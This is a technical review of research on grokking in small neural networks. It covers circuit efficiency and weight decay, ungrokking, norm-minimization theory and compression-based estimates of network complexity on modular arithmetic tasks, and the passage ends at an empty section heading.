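These numbers support the three-phase account's central claim that useful change precedes the jump. They are also evidence against a strict form of the "lazy-to-rich" account, proposed by Kumar and colleagues in 2023, in which the network's internal features stay nearly fixed until grokking begins, though the strength of this evidence depends on the setting. The fall on training inputs partly reflects memorization, because a network that has learned a table also groups its training inputs by answer. The test inputs are more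 informative, and at the lower end of their range 95% of the fall came after grokking had started, which is close to what the lazy-to-rich account predicts.

The study revises the account of the memorization phase. In the plain network trained on permutations, the critical dimension was already falling before training accuracy reached 100%, whereas restricted loss in the modular addition run stayed high throughout memorization. These results are compatible because a representation may become better sorted well before it contains a circuit that gives correct answers on its own.

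The evidence about the readout is harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between representations match the similarities between correct answers, separately for training and test inputs. A better match lets the readout learn faster. The match was much better for training inputs during the wait before grokking, and the gap closed as test accuracy rose. In the runs that did not grok, the gap was substantially smaller. They conclude that the readout is biased toward the training set. But the calculation uses only the encoder's outputs and the correct answers, not the readout's weights. The gap could equally come from an encoder that sorts familiar inputs better than new ones, which is what a partly memorized table would produce.

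*Two Speeds of Learning* does not test the cleanup directly. It splits the network only at the last layer, and leftovers of the memorized table may sit in the encoder, the readout or both. The three phases also come from a different training setup, a run on 30% of all ordered pairs. The study's modular addition transformer trained for only 500 epochs on 60% of all unordered pairs, so its delay before generalizing was far shorter.

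One of their cases reverses the usual order. They repeated the *Omnigrok* experiment in which a network groks on images of handwritten digits. The network starts with weights several times larger than normal and trains on only 1,000 of 60,000 images. While test accuracy stayed low, the encoder got worse. The critical dimension rose, and a new readout fitted to the encoder's outputs became less accurate. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. A long delay before generalization therefore does not prove that a network is learning something useful during that time.

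### Early signs and causes

The order of events can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. The steepest fall in squared weights began around epoch 9,400, after the network had built most of the circuit, so the fall cannot have caused that part to form. It could have contributed to the jump in test accuracy, or the removal of the table could have caused both.

The smooth fall in the weight norm between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 is more ambiguous because it overlaps with circuit formation. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives the formation of the circuit. The same curve would appear if the growing circuit made the table's heavier weights unnecessary and they then decayed. In that case, circuit formation would cause the norm to fall, even if the circuit needed weight decay to form. Testing the effect of the norm itself requires a separate experiment, such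 as holding the norm fixed and checking when the Fourier features appear.

Restricted loss also falls before test loss, but it makes little sense to call it a cause, because it measures the circuit without the interference that hides it in the full network. Its early fall shows that the circuit formed before test loss fell, but not what made the circuit grow.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) summarizes interventions that tested whether early signs of grokking also cause it, using six arithmetic operations modulo 97. Training mostly moved the weights within a few directions. Suppressing movement at right angles to those directions prevented grokking, so that movement was necessary in these runs. Increasing the curvature of the loss in the directions outside the main ones did not by itself make grokking come sooner.

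### Predicting the jump

Restricted and excluded loss are of little use for forecasting. The experimenter needs the finished network to know which frequencies to keep, and those frequencies differ from seed to seed. The version that checks all 56 frequencies avoids this problem but still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures improve fairly smoothly before the jump but that they have no general threshold for predicting when it will happen.

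Two preprints from April 2026 claim some progress. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) forecasts when a one-layer transformer will grok by tracking its spectral entropy as it approaches a threshold. Spectral entropy is low when a few components of a spectrum hold most of its strength. Across ten seeds, every final forecast was within 20% of the true time (6,000 steps for a network that groks at step 30,000), and the warning came at least 8,800 steps ahead and 12,370 on average. The threshold was about 0.61 for arithmetic modulo 97 and 0.655 for permutations, so a new task would probably need its own calibration on runs that had already grokked. The error can be measured only in runs that grok, so these ten results concern when a network will grok, not whether it will.

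*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) estimates a dimension from patterns in the training gradients and reports that, about 100 to 200 epochs in advance, this value separates runs that will grok from runs that will not. The value crosses 1, the level expected from plain random diffusion, at the moment of generalization. It crosses in opposite directions in transformers trained on modular addition and in plain networks trained on XOR, a simple logical task. The value may therefore still give a useful warning, but it cannot be a general measure of the network becoming simpler.

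## Why weight decay can favour the circuit over the table

A network that has memorized its training pairs already gets all of them right, so it is not obvious why further training should replace the table with anything else. The most developed causal answer comes from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), by Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argue that two forces keep acting on the network after memorization, and that together these shift weight to whichever part of the network produces higher scores from smaller weights.

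### Scores up, weights down

The training loss, cross-entropy, can get very close to zero but never reaches it. If the correct answer leads each of the 112 wrong ones by 5 points, the network gives it a probability of about 57%. Doubling all the scores raises the lead to 10 points and the probability to 99.5%. Varma and colleagues prove that once the correct answer leads on every training pair, multiplying all scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss. A network usually gets larger scores from larger weights, so the loss keeps pushing the weights up. Weight decay pushes them down, and training settles where the two effects balance.

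If the network contains both a table and a general circuit, this balance applies to each of them. Circuit efficiency is how large a correct-answer score a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Adding norm to the more efficient of the two gains more score for the same penalty, so training can keep the scores on the training pairs unchanged and still reduce the penalty by strengthening one and weakening the other. On this account, grokking needs three ingredients:

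1. The task allows both a general circuit and a memorized table, and each fits the training pairs.
2. The circuit is more efficient than the table.
3. The network learns the circuit more slowly than the table.

### A simulation with two circuits

Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients are enough in a simulation without a neural network. The circuit and the table are each a fixed list of answers. The circuit's list is right on every pair, while the table's is right on the training pairs and confidently wrong on unseen ones. Training adjusts only the strength of each list, w_G for the circuit and w_M for the table. On a training pair, the correct answer scores w_G + w_M and the other 112 answers score zero. On an unseen pair, the correct answer scores w_G and one wrong answer scores w_M.

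Weight decay penalizes a list more as its strength grows. A list at strength w has norm P × w^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength 1. κ describes how fast scores grow with the weights and equals the number of layers in a plain network without bias terms. The researchers set κ to 1.2.

Each strength is the product of two numbers, which training adjusts separately. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so their starting values control the initial learning speed. For both the table and the circuit, one number starts at zero. The other starts at 1 for the table and at 0.005 for the circuit, so the circuit's first updates are about 200 times smaller.

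| Run | P, circuit | P, table | Circuit's starting number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | The circuit starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and replaces the table. Test loss drops late and the total norm falls. |
| Inefficient circuit | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | The circuit never grows and test loss stays high. |
| Equal learning speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss, so there is no grokking. |

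The researchers also prove that, at the best solution, the more efficient of the two lists has all the strength if κ is 2 or more. If κ is below 2, both lists survive, with strengths proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At κ = 1.2 that exponent is −3, so a table that needs twice the norm has an eighth of the circuit's strength. A network could therefore generalize perfectly and still contain a weak table.

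The simulation shows that grokking follows from the three ingredients, but because the researchers chose the norms by hand, it can't show that real networks have them.

### Why the table gets more expensive

Varma and colleagues explain the second ingredient by considering the effect of adding one more example to the training set. If a network already predicts the new answer, it can stay as it is, and its efficiency doesn't change. If it gets the answer wrong, it needs a larger norm to correct it. A general circuit always predicts the new answer, but a table gets nearly every new example wrong, so the table's efficiency should fall as the training set grows.

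A very small table should need a smaller weight norm than the circuit, and a very large one should need a larger norm. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that both solutions have to give the correct answer a score of 10, that the circuit needs a norm of 30 to do so, and that each memorized example adds 0.9 to the table's squared norm.

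| Training pairs | Table's norm | Circuit's norm | Table's score per unit of norm | Circuit's score per unit of norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

With these numbers the critical dataset size is 1,000, and below it weight decay favours the table. Making the decay ten times stronger multiplies both penalties by ten and does not move the crossing point, so Varma and colleagues predict that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. The prediction assumes that the norms of the table and the circuit grow in the same way as their scores rise. If they grow differently, changing the strength could move the crossing point.

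Nanda and colleagues found that at p = 53 the network generalized only with stronger weight decay. This seems to contradict the theory, unless the weaker decay also favoured the circuit but worked too slowly for the network to generalize before the run ended.

### Measuring efficiency

To measure the two efficiencies separately, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only a table or only a circuit. They used the same addition task and type of transformer as Nanda and colleagues. To get a table, they trained on random labels and assumed that the network's whole norm was used for memorizing them. To get a circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the scores. They varied the seed, weight decay and dataset size, and recorded each run's norm and score for the correct answer.

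They then sorted the runs into six groups with similar scores. Within a group, the table's norm rose with the dataset size and the circuit's stayed flat, as they had predicted. The norms also varied widely between seeds, especially for the tables, and the tables with the smallest norms were more efficient than the circuits. The researchers suggest that some sets of frequencies make a more efficient circuit than others, and that the random starting weights determine which set a network ends up with.

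Random labels overstate the weight norm the table needs, so the true critical dataset size may be larger than the estimate from these measurements. The circuit's weight norm is known only for large training sets, where training produces a nearly pure circuit. Assuming that it stays the same for smaller sets is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for a circuit that doesn't store examples.

One ordinary grokking run shows that the norm can also fall for another reason. The network had memorized its training pairs by step 200, when its norm peaked. From then until step 1,500, the norm fell while the scores from the table and the circuit both rose. Norm was not yet moving from the table to the circuit, and the researchers suggest that weight decay was removing weights that neither used. Test loss started to fall only around step 3,500. A falling norm early in the delay is therefore weak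 evidence that the circuit is replacing the table.

### Ungrokking

The theory also implies that a network should return to the memorized table if its training set becomes too small. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair in the addition task until they answered all of them correctly, then continued training on a small subset. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the total, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy remained high with the larger subsets but collapsed with the smaller ones, and they call this collapse ungrokking.

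Final accuracy changed sharply with subset size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay, the curves almost coincided, as predicted. They also tested nine other tasks with modular arithmetic or permutations. Accuracy fell in many of those networks too, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the drop again came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of decay.

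Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Here, though, the network had already seen every pair in the subset and had answered each one correctly with the circuit. The only change was that the other examples were gone, while the loss and weight decay continued to act on the weights.

Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for circuit efficiency because the researchers predicted it before looking for it, and because the rival explanations they discuss do not obviously account for it. For instance, if grokking were only a slow search for a good internal representation, a network that already had one should have kept it.

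The experiment also means that weight decay favours high scores at low norm, whether or not the solution generalizes. With 390 training pairs, a table reaches those scores at a lower norm than the circuit does. The rule still has the shorter description, since listing the 390 answers takes about 2,700 bits and a program for modular addition takes a few hundred. Weight norm and description length can therefore rank the same two solutions in opposite orders, and a low norm indicates the general circuit only when the training set is large enough.

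### Semi-grokking and the limits of one threshold

Near the critical dataset size, the table and the circuit should be about equally strong. Training could then select one or keep a mixture, depending on how norm and scores scale. A mixture would show up as semi-grokking, a late rise in test accuracy that stops well short of 100%.

Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs, ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six runs ended with clear semi-grokking, and many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect the network had found a more efficient version of the circuit.

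Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allowed it but did not require it. The researchers also expect that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalized fully with more training, so some of the six may have been slow cases of ordinary grokking.

The runs do show that a critical dataset size is hard to find by training from scratch. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization after 40,000 epochs with 20% of the pairs, about 2,550. Yet some networks in the later experiment generalized with fewer pairs after millions of epochs. A network that fails to grok within a fixed number of steps may only need more time to form the circuit.

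The starting weights also matter. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that began with a finished circuit reached the same accuracy on 800 to 1,000. In every run the researchers compared, the networks that started from the circuit also ended with a lower training loss, so training from random weights had not reached the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

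Other studies use similar terms for a threshold they locate from test accuracy. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found that, at the critical size, a small transformer memorized its modular addition examples within 500 steps and generalized after about 3,500. With more data it generalized after about 500, and with less it only memorized. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies networks of 12 thousand weights and treats a threshold in the fraction of the table used for training as the counterpart of the critical dataset size. Neither threshold directly measures the dataset size at which the circuit and the table are equally efficient, because learning speed also affects when a network generalizes.

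### Norm minimization among zero-loss solutions

The circuit-efficiency explanation compares two finished solutions, while a newer line of theory describes the path between them. It starts from the idea that a network with many more weights than it needs can fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways. These solutions form a connected surface in the space of all possible weights, and weight decay can move the network slowly along it.

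*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model learns from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Training starts at (−1, 1). The loss changes both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and within about ten steps the model is near (0, 2). There it fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Over a few hundred further steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line to (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly, and the sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 2.

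Musat proves that, close to the zero-loss surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the surface. The loss pulls the network back when it drifts off the surface but exerts almost no force along it. Weight decay can therefore move the network along the surface in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

The same example shows that a low-norm solution need not be correct. If the rule to learn had been "double the second number", weights of (0, 2) would have been correct, and weight decay would have moved the model away from them. The training example fits both rules, and weight decay favours addition because addition's weights happen to have the smaller norm.

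Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a similar result for a broad class of losses. As the decay strength λ approaches zero, training splits into two phases. The network first follows nearly the path it would take without decay, until it reaches a set of solutions. After a time of order 1/λ, it starts to drift along that set toward a lower norm. In one experiment, the model had to fill in a 20 × 20 grid of numbers from half its entries. The grid was built from three simple patterns, but the model could use up to ten. It fitted the visible entries almost immediately with many patterns, but got the hidden entries wrong. With λ = 0.001, all but three patterns then faded, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the whole grid.

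Both results depend on strong assumptions:

- Training follows a continuous path, as if each step were infinitely small.
- Weight decay is vanishingly weak.
- The network's output, or its loss, changes smoothly with the weights, which rules out the common ReLU unit.
- The network can reach a perfect fit with finite weights. Musat works only with squared error, and the theorem of Boursier and colleagues excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate all the answers.

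The last condition excludes the standard grokking run. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network's scores grow, so no finite weights bring it to zero, and the run of Nanda and colleagues also used AdamW with a decay strength of 1. Boursier and colleagues add that their theorem concerns only the norm and doesn't by itself imply a lower test loss. The theorem also allows the drift to end at a solution whose norm is lowest only among nearby solutions, which would fit the finding that a network's starting point affects where it ends up.

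Musat brings the theory closer to grokking by simulating modular addition for p = 37. The training set contained 70% of the 703 unordered pairs, and the network had 512 hidden units, more than the number of training pairs. Instead of the usual training, a formula set the last layer at every step to the smallest weights that fit the training answers exactly, so the training loss was always zero. The first layer changed to reduce the combined squared norm of both layers. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The numbers were also arranged in circles by then, as in the trigonometric circuit.

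The simulation is direct evidence that pressure toward a low norm can build the circuit, because it contains no other pressure. It does not prove that the circuit forms this way in an ordinary run. Musat also trained small networks normally, with squared error, and compared each update with the direction that reduces the norm fastest without raising the loss. The updates matched that direction most closely during grokking.

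The theory also makes a prediction about timing: the delay should be inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found a weaker relationship, with the time to generalization proportional to λ^−0.64. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, found a stronger one, with an exponent of about −1.26 and an uncertainty of 0.21. They turned the theory into a formula for the number of steps between memorization and generalization:

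delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_mem is the squared norm at memorization, V* is the squared norm at which the network generalizes, and η is the learning rate. κ is a correction for AdamW, unrelated to the κ in the two-circuit simulation. Truong and colleagues measured κ at about 0.24 for one-layer transformers, so the norm shrank about four times more slowly than under plain gradient descent. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the squared norm would take about 3,400 steps to fall to a fifth of its value. After they calibrated κ and V* on one setting, the formula was off by an average of 17.7% on 26 other runs, whose delays differed by a factor of up to 41.

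The fit is good for such a simple formula, but the formula assumes that the table has a larger norm than the circuit. On sparse parity, the norm rose during training, and the researchers place that task outside the formula's range. None of six networks generalized after they froze the norm (which also changes the effective learning rate) or switched off weight decay at memorization.

### Grokking without weight decay

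One objection is that some networks grok without weight decay, as one of the first published runs did. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular arithmetic networks that did so while their norm increased, and argues that circuit efficiency therefore cannot explain the switch. Varma and colleagues had already called grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their account, but they consider the account incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends to favour efficient circuits (implicit regularization) and that weight decay adds to this tendency. This would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay gets weaker but can still happen without any.

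Theory and experiment both support the reply for classification with cross-entropy. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved that, for a large class of networks, gradient descent without a weight penalty tends to increase the correct answer's lead relative to the size of the weights. This ratio is close to the definition of efficiency. Mohamadi and colleagues combine this theorem with their own analysis of modular addition to conclude that, with enough training data, gradient descent eventually finds a general solution. Their one-layer transformers grokked with a negligible weight penalty of 10⁻²⁰.

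The theorem also weakens the argument based on a rising norm. Efficiency is a ratio, so it can improve while the norm grows, as long as the scores grow faster. *When Data Falls Short* compares the norm of the final network with its norm at the start of training, but a test of circuit efficiency would compare the final network with a table that produces the same scores. The experiments do refute the simpler claim that the norm must fall for a network to grok.

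The reply works less well for squared error, which no longer rewards larger scores once the model fits the data exactly. Boursier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no grokking in such tasks without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob provided a counterexample in 2026. They solved on paper a model that has one faint useful feature among many random ones and groks under squared error without decay. Implicit regularization isn't needed to explain this. When the model groks, the random features cannot fit the training answers completely, so the loss itself keeps pushing the model toward the useful feature. When there are more random features than training examples, they can fit everything, and the model does no better than guessing on new data.

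Weight decay can even prevent grokking in this model. With a feature strength of 0.01, the two weights that multiply the useful feature need a product of 100 to produce the whole answer, so the general solution incurs a large penalty. In an experiment with 400 examples and 360 random features, a decay strength of 0.001 kept the model from reaching the target of 95% test accuracy, while lower strengths did not. The strength of decay therefore affects which solution the model ends up with, unlike in the ungrokking experiments. The penalty grows in proportion to the useful feature's contribution but with the square of the random features' contribution, which breaks the assumption behind a fixed critical dataset size.

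Implicit regularization is thus a plausible addition to the circuit-efficiency account of the standard grokking task, but Varma and colleagues did not measure it, and adding it makes their account harder to refute. The extended account would be hard to defend if networks without weight decay reliably learned the circuit from training sets so small that the table was more efficient.

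## Measuring a network's description length by lossy compression

A small weight norm doesn't guarantee a short description, so DeMoss and colleagues tried to estimate description length itself by compressing a network's weights at many points in training. Their project page gives the example of a network whose weights all equal 10. It has ten times the norm of one whose weights all equal 1, yet both take one line to describe.

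They compress a simplified copy of the weights, and most of the method consists of deciding which simplifications are harmless.

### Why zipping the raw weights shows almost nothing

A computer usually stores each weight in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. Many of the later digits come from the random starting weights or chance variation in training. Suppose the network would work just as well with every weight rounded to the nearest tenth. A weight between −1 and 1 would then have 21 possible values, which take about 4.4 bits, and the other 27 or so bits would be noise. A lossless compressor such as gzip or bzip2 has to reproduce all 32 bits exactly, so it can't shrink the noise.

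DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights of a one-layer network, which take up more than 800 kilobytes. The compressed file size barely changed during training. On an enlarged scale, the curves for regularized networks dipped around step 1,000, about when those networks generalized. The researchers suggest that such small changes may reflect patterns that happen to suit the compressor.

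*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness on a different task. The team trained four plain networks, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, on growing numbers of clothing images. Test accuracy improved with more data, but the gzip size of the raw weights had no meaningful relationship to it.

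No general method can strip out the noise, because whether a string is random is undecidable. DeMoss and colleagues borrowed a workaround from a 2014 study by Scott Aaronson and colleagues, who simulated two liquids mixing. Aaronson's group smoothed and rounded each state of the simulation before compressing it, and the file size rose and then fell as the liquids mixed. But the amount of smoothing was arbitrary, and compressing a neural network requires a better criterion for what to discard.

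### A tolerance on the training loss

The criterion that DeMoss and colleagues chose is the training loss. If θ stands for the network's weights, θ̂ for a simplified copy and L for the loss on the training pairs, they accept the copy when

|L(θ) − L(θ̂)| < ε,

where ε is a tolerance set in advance. They compare this to JPEG, which discards image detail that the human eye barely notices.

The main results use ε = 1, which is a loose tolerance. A network that has memorized its training pairs has a loss near zero, so its compressed copy is allowed a loss of almost 1. A network would have about that loss if it gave every correct answer a probability of 37%, or if it answered four-fifths of the pairs correctly with near certainty and gave every possible answer equal probability on the rest.

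The minimum description length principle can justify such a tolerance. With 20% of the pairs modulo 113, the training set has about 2,550 examples. An extra loss of 1 adds about 1.44 bits per example, or 3,700 bits in total. If the coarser copy saves more than that, the combined description gets shorter. The researchers note that the principle therefore implies a best ε for each network, although their main curves keep it fixed at 1. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a similar rule, rounding language models more and more coarsely until the loss has risen by 0.5.

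The tolerance should also make the estimate start near zero, even though the untrained network's weights are 800 kilobytes of random digits. An untrained network with small random weights has almost the same loss as a copy with every weight set to zero, so that copy is within the tolerance, and it compresses to an almost empty file. The estimate should rise once the network has learned enough that setting its weights to zero would raise the loss beyond the tolerance.

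### Truncating, rounding and searching

DeMoss and colleagues simplify the weights in two ways. The first, low-rank approximation, treats a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and drops the weakest patterns. It keeps the fewest patterns whose singular values add up to at least a fraction τ of the total. For example, if the singular values are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10, τ = 0.8 keeps the strongest two patterns and τ = 0.9 keeps the strongest three.

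Dropping patterns saves space only if few remain. The matrix that feeds the 512 hidden units has 128 × 512 = 65,536 entries, while storing k patterns takes k × (128 + 512) numbers. Ten patterns take 6,400 numbers, about a tenth of the original, but with more than 102 patterns, the full matrix takes less space.

The second simplification rounds every number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ. With Δ = 0.1, both 0.4837 and 0.5120 become 0.5. The rounded file contains many repeated values, so a compressor can make it smaller.

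The full procedure for one saved copy of the network is:

1. Choose a pair of settings, τ and Δ.
2. Replace each weight matrix by its strongest patterns, as τ dictates, wherever this saves space.
3. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of Δ.
4. Measure the training loss of the simplified network. If it differs from the original loss by ε or more, reject the copy.
5. Otherwise compress the copy with bzip2 and record the file size.
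6. Use the results so far to choose a more promising pair of settings, and repeat.

The complexity estimate is the size of the smallest file found. Step 6 uses Bayesian optimization, a search method that picks each trial using a statistical model of the results so far. A rejected copy counts as having infinite size. Every matrix uses the same τ and Δ, but the number of surviving patterns can differ between matrices.

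DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. If naive compression barely shrinks the raw files, a one-layer network would compress to roughly 20 to 30 kilobytes. That is still about ten times the size of a plain list of the training answers, which takes about 17,400 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes.

### Results on four operations

The experiments used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The networks for addition and multiplication had one transformer layer and trained on 20% of the input pairs. The networks for subtraction and division had two layers and trained on 30%. The optimizer was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, and the main curves average six seeds.

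The researchers compared networks without regularization, networks with weight decay of strength 1, and networks with their own new regularizer. All the regularized networks grokked and none of the unregularized ones did. The regularized networks grokked even on addition with 20% of the pairs, where Nanda and colleagues had seen no generalization at the same decay strength. The two studies may differ in details such as run length or batch size.

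In the regularized networks, the compressed size rose as training accuracy approached 100%, peaked around memorization, and fell as test accuracy rose. In the unregularized networks, it rose and stayed high. The rise and fall appeared at every tolerance the researchers tried, and a looser tolerance gave smaller files throughout.

The networks' effective rank, a measure of how many patterns a matrix really uses, followed a similar course. It fell as the regularized networks generalized and stayed near its maximum in the unregularized ones. The calculation starts by dividing the singular values by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The spectral entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective rank is e raised to that entropy. A matrix with k equally strong patterns has an effective rank of k. For the example with singular values 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 1.24 and the effective rank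 is 3.4.

### What the compressed size depends on

The fall in complexity does not appear with every method of simplification. In an appendix, DeMoss and colleagues repeated the measurement with rounding alone, and the estimates were about twice as large. For addition and subtraction, the networks trained with weight decay no longer showed a clear rise and fall, even though they had grokked.

The trigonometric circuit is a likely explanation. With five frequencies, its key matrices are combinations of about ten patterns, but the individual entries of each matrix can all differ, so rounding them leaves little repetition for bzip2 to compress. Low-rank approximation captures this structure. The fall in compressed size in these runs therefore depends heavily on a fall in rank, and a compressor without the low-rank step would have missed the transition.

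The theory behind the method doesn't guarantee that description length falls during grokking. DeMoss and colleagues define the ideal quantity as the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest weights whose loss lies within ε of the original network's, whether or not those weights resemble the original ones. Memorizing and generalizing networks both have a training loss near zero, so nearly the same sets of weights qualify for both, including sets that implement the general algorithm. The ideal quantity would therefore be about the same before and after grokking. The measured size can differ because the search is limited to copies made by truncating and rounding the network's own weights.

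The Kolmogorov complexity of a network's exact weights would hardly change during training. If a run is reproducible, a program containing the training code, the random seed and the number of steps can print the weights at any point, including their noise, and only the number of steps changes. The size after lossy compression is best understood as the amount of detail in a given set of weights that the training loss depends on, given the simplifications the researchers allow. It is still a sensible way to compare a memorized table with a circuit that computes the general algorithm.

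A network with higher scores can lose more detail before its loss changes much. If the correct answer leads each of the 112 others by 10 points, a compressed copy can lose 5.8 points of that lead and stay within the loss tolerance ε = 1. If the lead is 5 points, the copy can lose only 1.6. The compressed size could therefore fall because the scores grew, even if the network's computation stayed the same.

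In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a plain network on addition modulo 97 with squared error, then removed the weakest patterns from its first weight matrix. Shortly before generalization, the network needed about 119 of 128 patterns to keep 99% of its test accuracy, and later it needed only 65. But keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values took 122 patterns at both points. The gap between the network's output for the correct answer and its highest output for a wrong one had grown, so its outputs could change more before any answer changed.

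Growing scores are unlikely to explain the whole result of DeMoss and colleagues, because scores grow most freely without regularization, yet the compressed size of the unregularized networks stayed high.

### The spectral entropy penalty

DeMoss and colleagues also wanted to push networks toward low complexity during training. They argue that the information a weight can hold scales as log(λ/δ), where λ is the weight's range and δ is its precision. Weight decay limits the range, but halving the range saves only one bit per weight.

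Their regularizer therefore combines three parts:

- **Weight noise.** At every step, they add random noise of scale δ to each weight, compute the gradient from the noisy weights and apply it to the clean ones. Detail finer than the noise can't help the network. They used δ = 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for the other two operations.
- **A spectral entropy penalty.** They add 0.1 times the spectral entropy to the loss, which, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes, encourages low-rank matrices. Lowering one matrix's effective rank from 128 to 10 reduces its entropy by about 2.5 and the penalty by about 0.25. That is a large reward when the training loss is already close to zero.
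- **Weight decay**, at the same strength as in the comparison networks.

Networks trained this way grokked and ended with the lowest effective rank and the smallest files. The experiment doesn't show which part of the method was responsible, because weight decay alone also produced grokking and the researchers did not report runs with only the noise or only the entropy penalty.

The smaller files are also partly a result of the training method. The penalty lowers the quantity that determines how many patterns the compressor needs, and the noise makes the network tolerate the compressor's rounding. A network trained this way should compress well whether or not it has learned the rule, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether simplicity causes generalization.

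### What the generalization bound guarantees

DeMoss and colleagues connect their measure to generalization through a bound taken from Lotfi and colleagues (2024). With probability at least 1 − δ (here a small chance of failure, unrelated to the noise scale),

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity and n is the number of training examples. An upper limit on K from compression therefore gives one on the error.

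An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is informative only if the square root is below 1. For a network with no training errors, K must therefore be below about 2n. With n at about 2,550, that is roughly 5,100 bits, less than a kilobyte. The table gives the bound for several values of K, using base-2 logarithms and δ = 0.05.

| What K describes | K in bits | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
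| A 300-bit program for the rule | 300 | 25% |
| The largest informative case | about 5,080 | 100% |
| A plain list of the training answers | about 17,400 | 185% |
| A compressed network of 25 kilobytes | 200,000 | 626% |

The limit is about 2 bits per training example, while a table of arbitrary answers needs 6.8 bits. A network below this limit could not be storing such a table, so an informative bound would have been strong evidence that it had learned a rule.

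DeMoss and colleagues report that all their bounds are vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing, although their regularizer gave the lowest values in every task. They attribute this to the small dataset and to networks with far too many weights. The dataset alone is a severe limit, since even the 300-bit program is only guaranteed an error of at most 25%. Guaranteeing an error below 10% would take a K of about 36 bits, which is probably too short for any program that adds modulo 113.

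A network's estimated complexity can fall by more than half while the bound stays far above 100%. The bound therefore doesn't quantitatively support a link between the fall in complexity and the rise in test accuracy. The argument for that link depends on the correlation in the training curves.

### The claim of a central mechanism

In their conclusion, DeMoss and colleagues suggest that a complexity phase transition is "the central mechanism driving the grokking phenomenon". They regard a small weight norm, which the circuit-efficiency account emphasizes, as one of several ways a network can be simple.

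The data support a weaker claim, that compressed size tracks the shift from table to circuit. Compressed size fell in the runs that generalized and stayed high in those that didn't, on four operations and at several tolerances. Even this claim rests on one prime and one training fraction per task. The runs that failed to generalize also had no weight decay. Weight decay by itself removes leftover starting weights and should make a network easier to compress. A better comparison would include networks trained with weight decay that memorize but never generalize.

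The experiments cannot show that the fall in complexity causes generalization, because the researchers never changed compressed size alone. They also did not report how many steps separated this fall from the rise in test accuracy. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), which builds on their work, is more cautious. It found that geometric and algorithmic estimates of complexity dropped together during grokking, but described its explanation for transformers as a hypothesis, "not a proof about SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method).

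Networks can also compress to a small file without grokking. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) measured compressibility by deleting the smallest weights and tracking accuracy, and found that networks that generalized without a delay could be more compressible than networks that grokked.

### Later tests of the rise and fall

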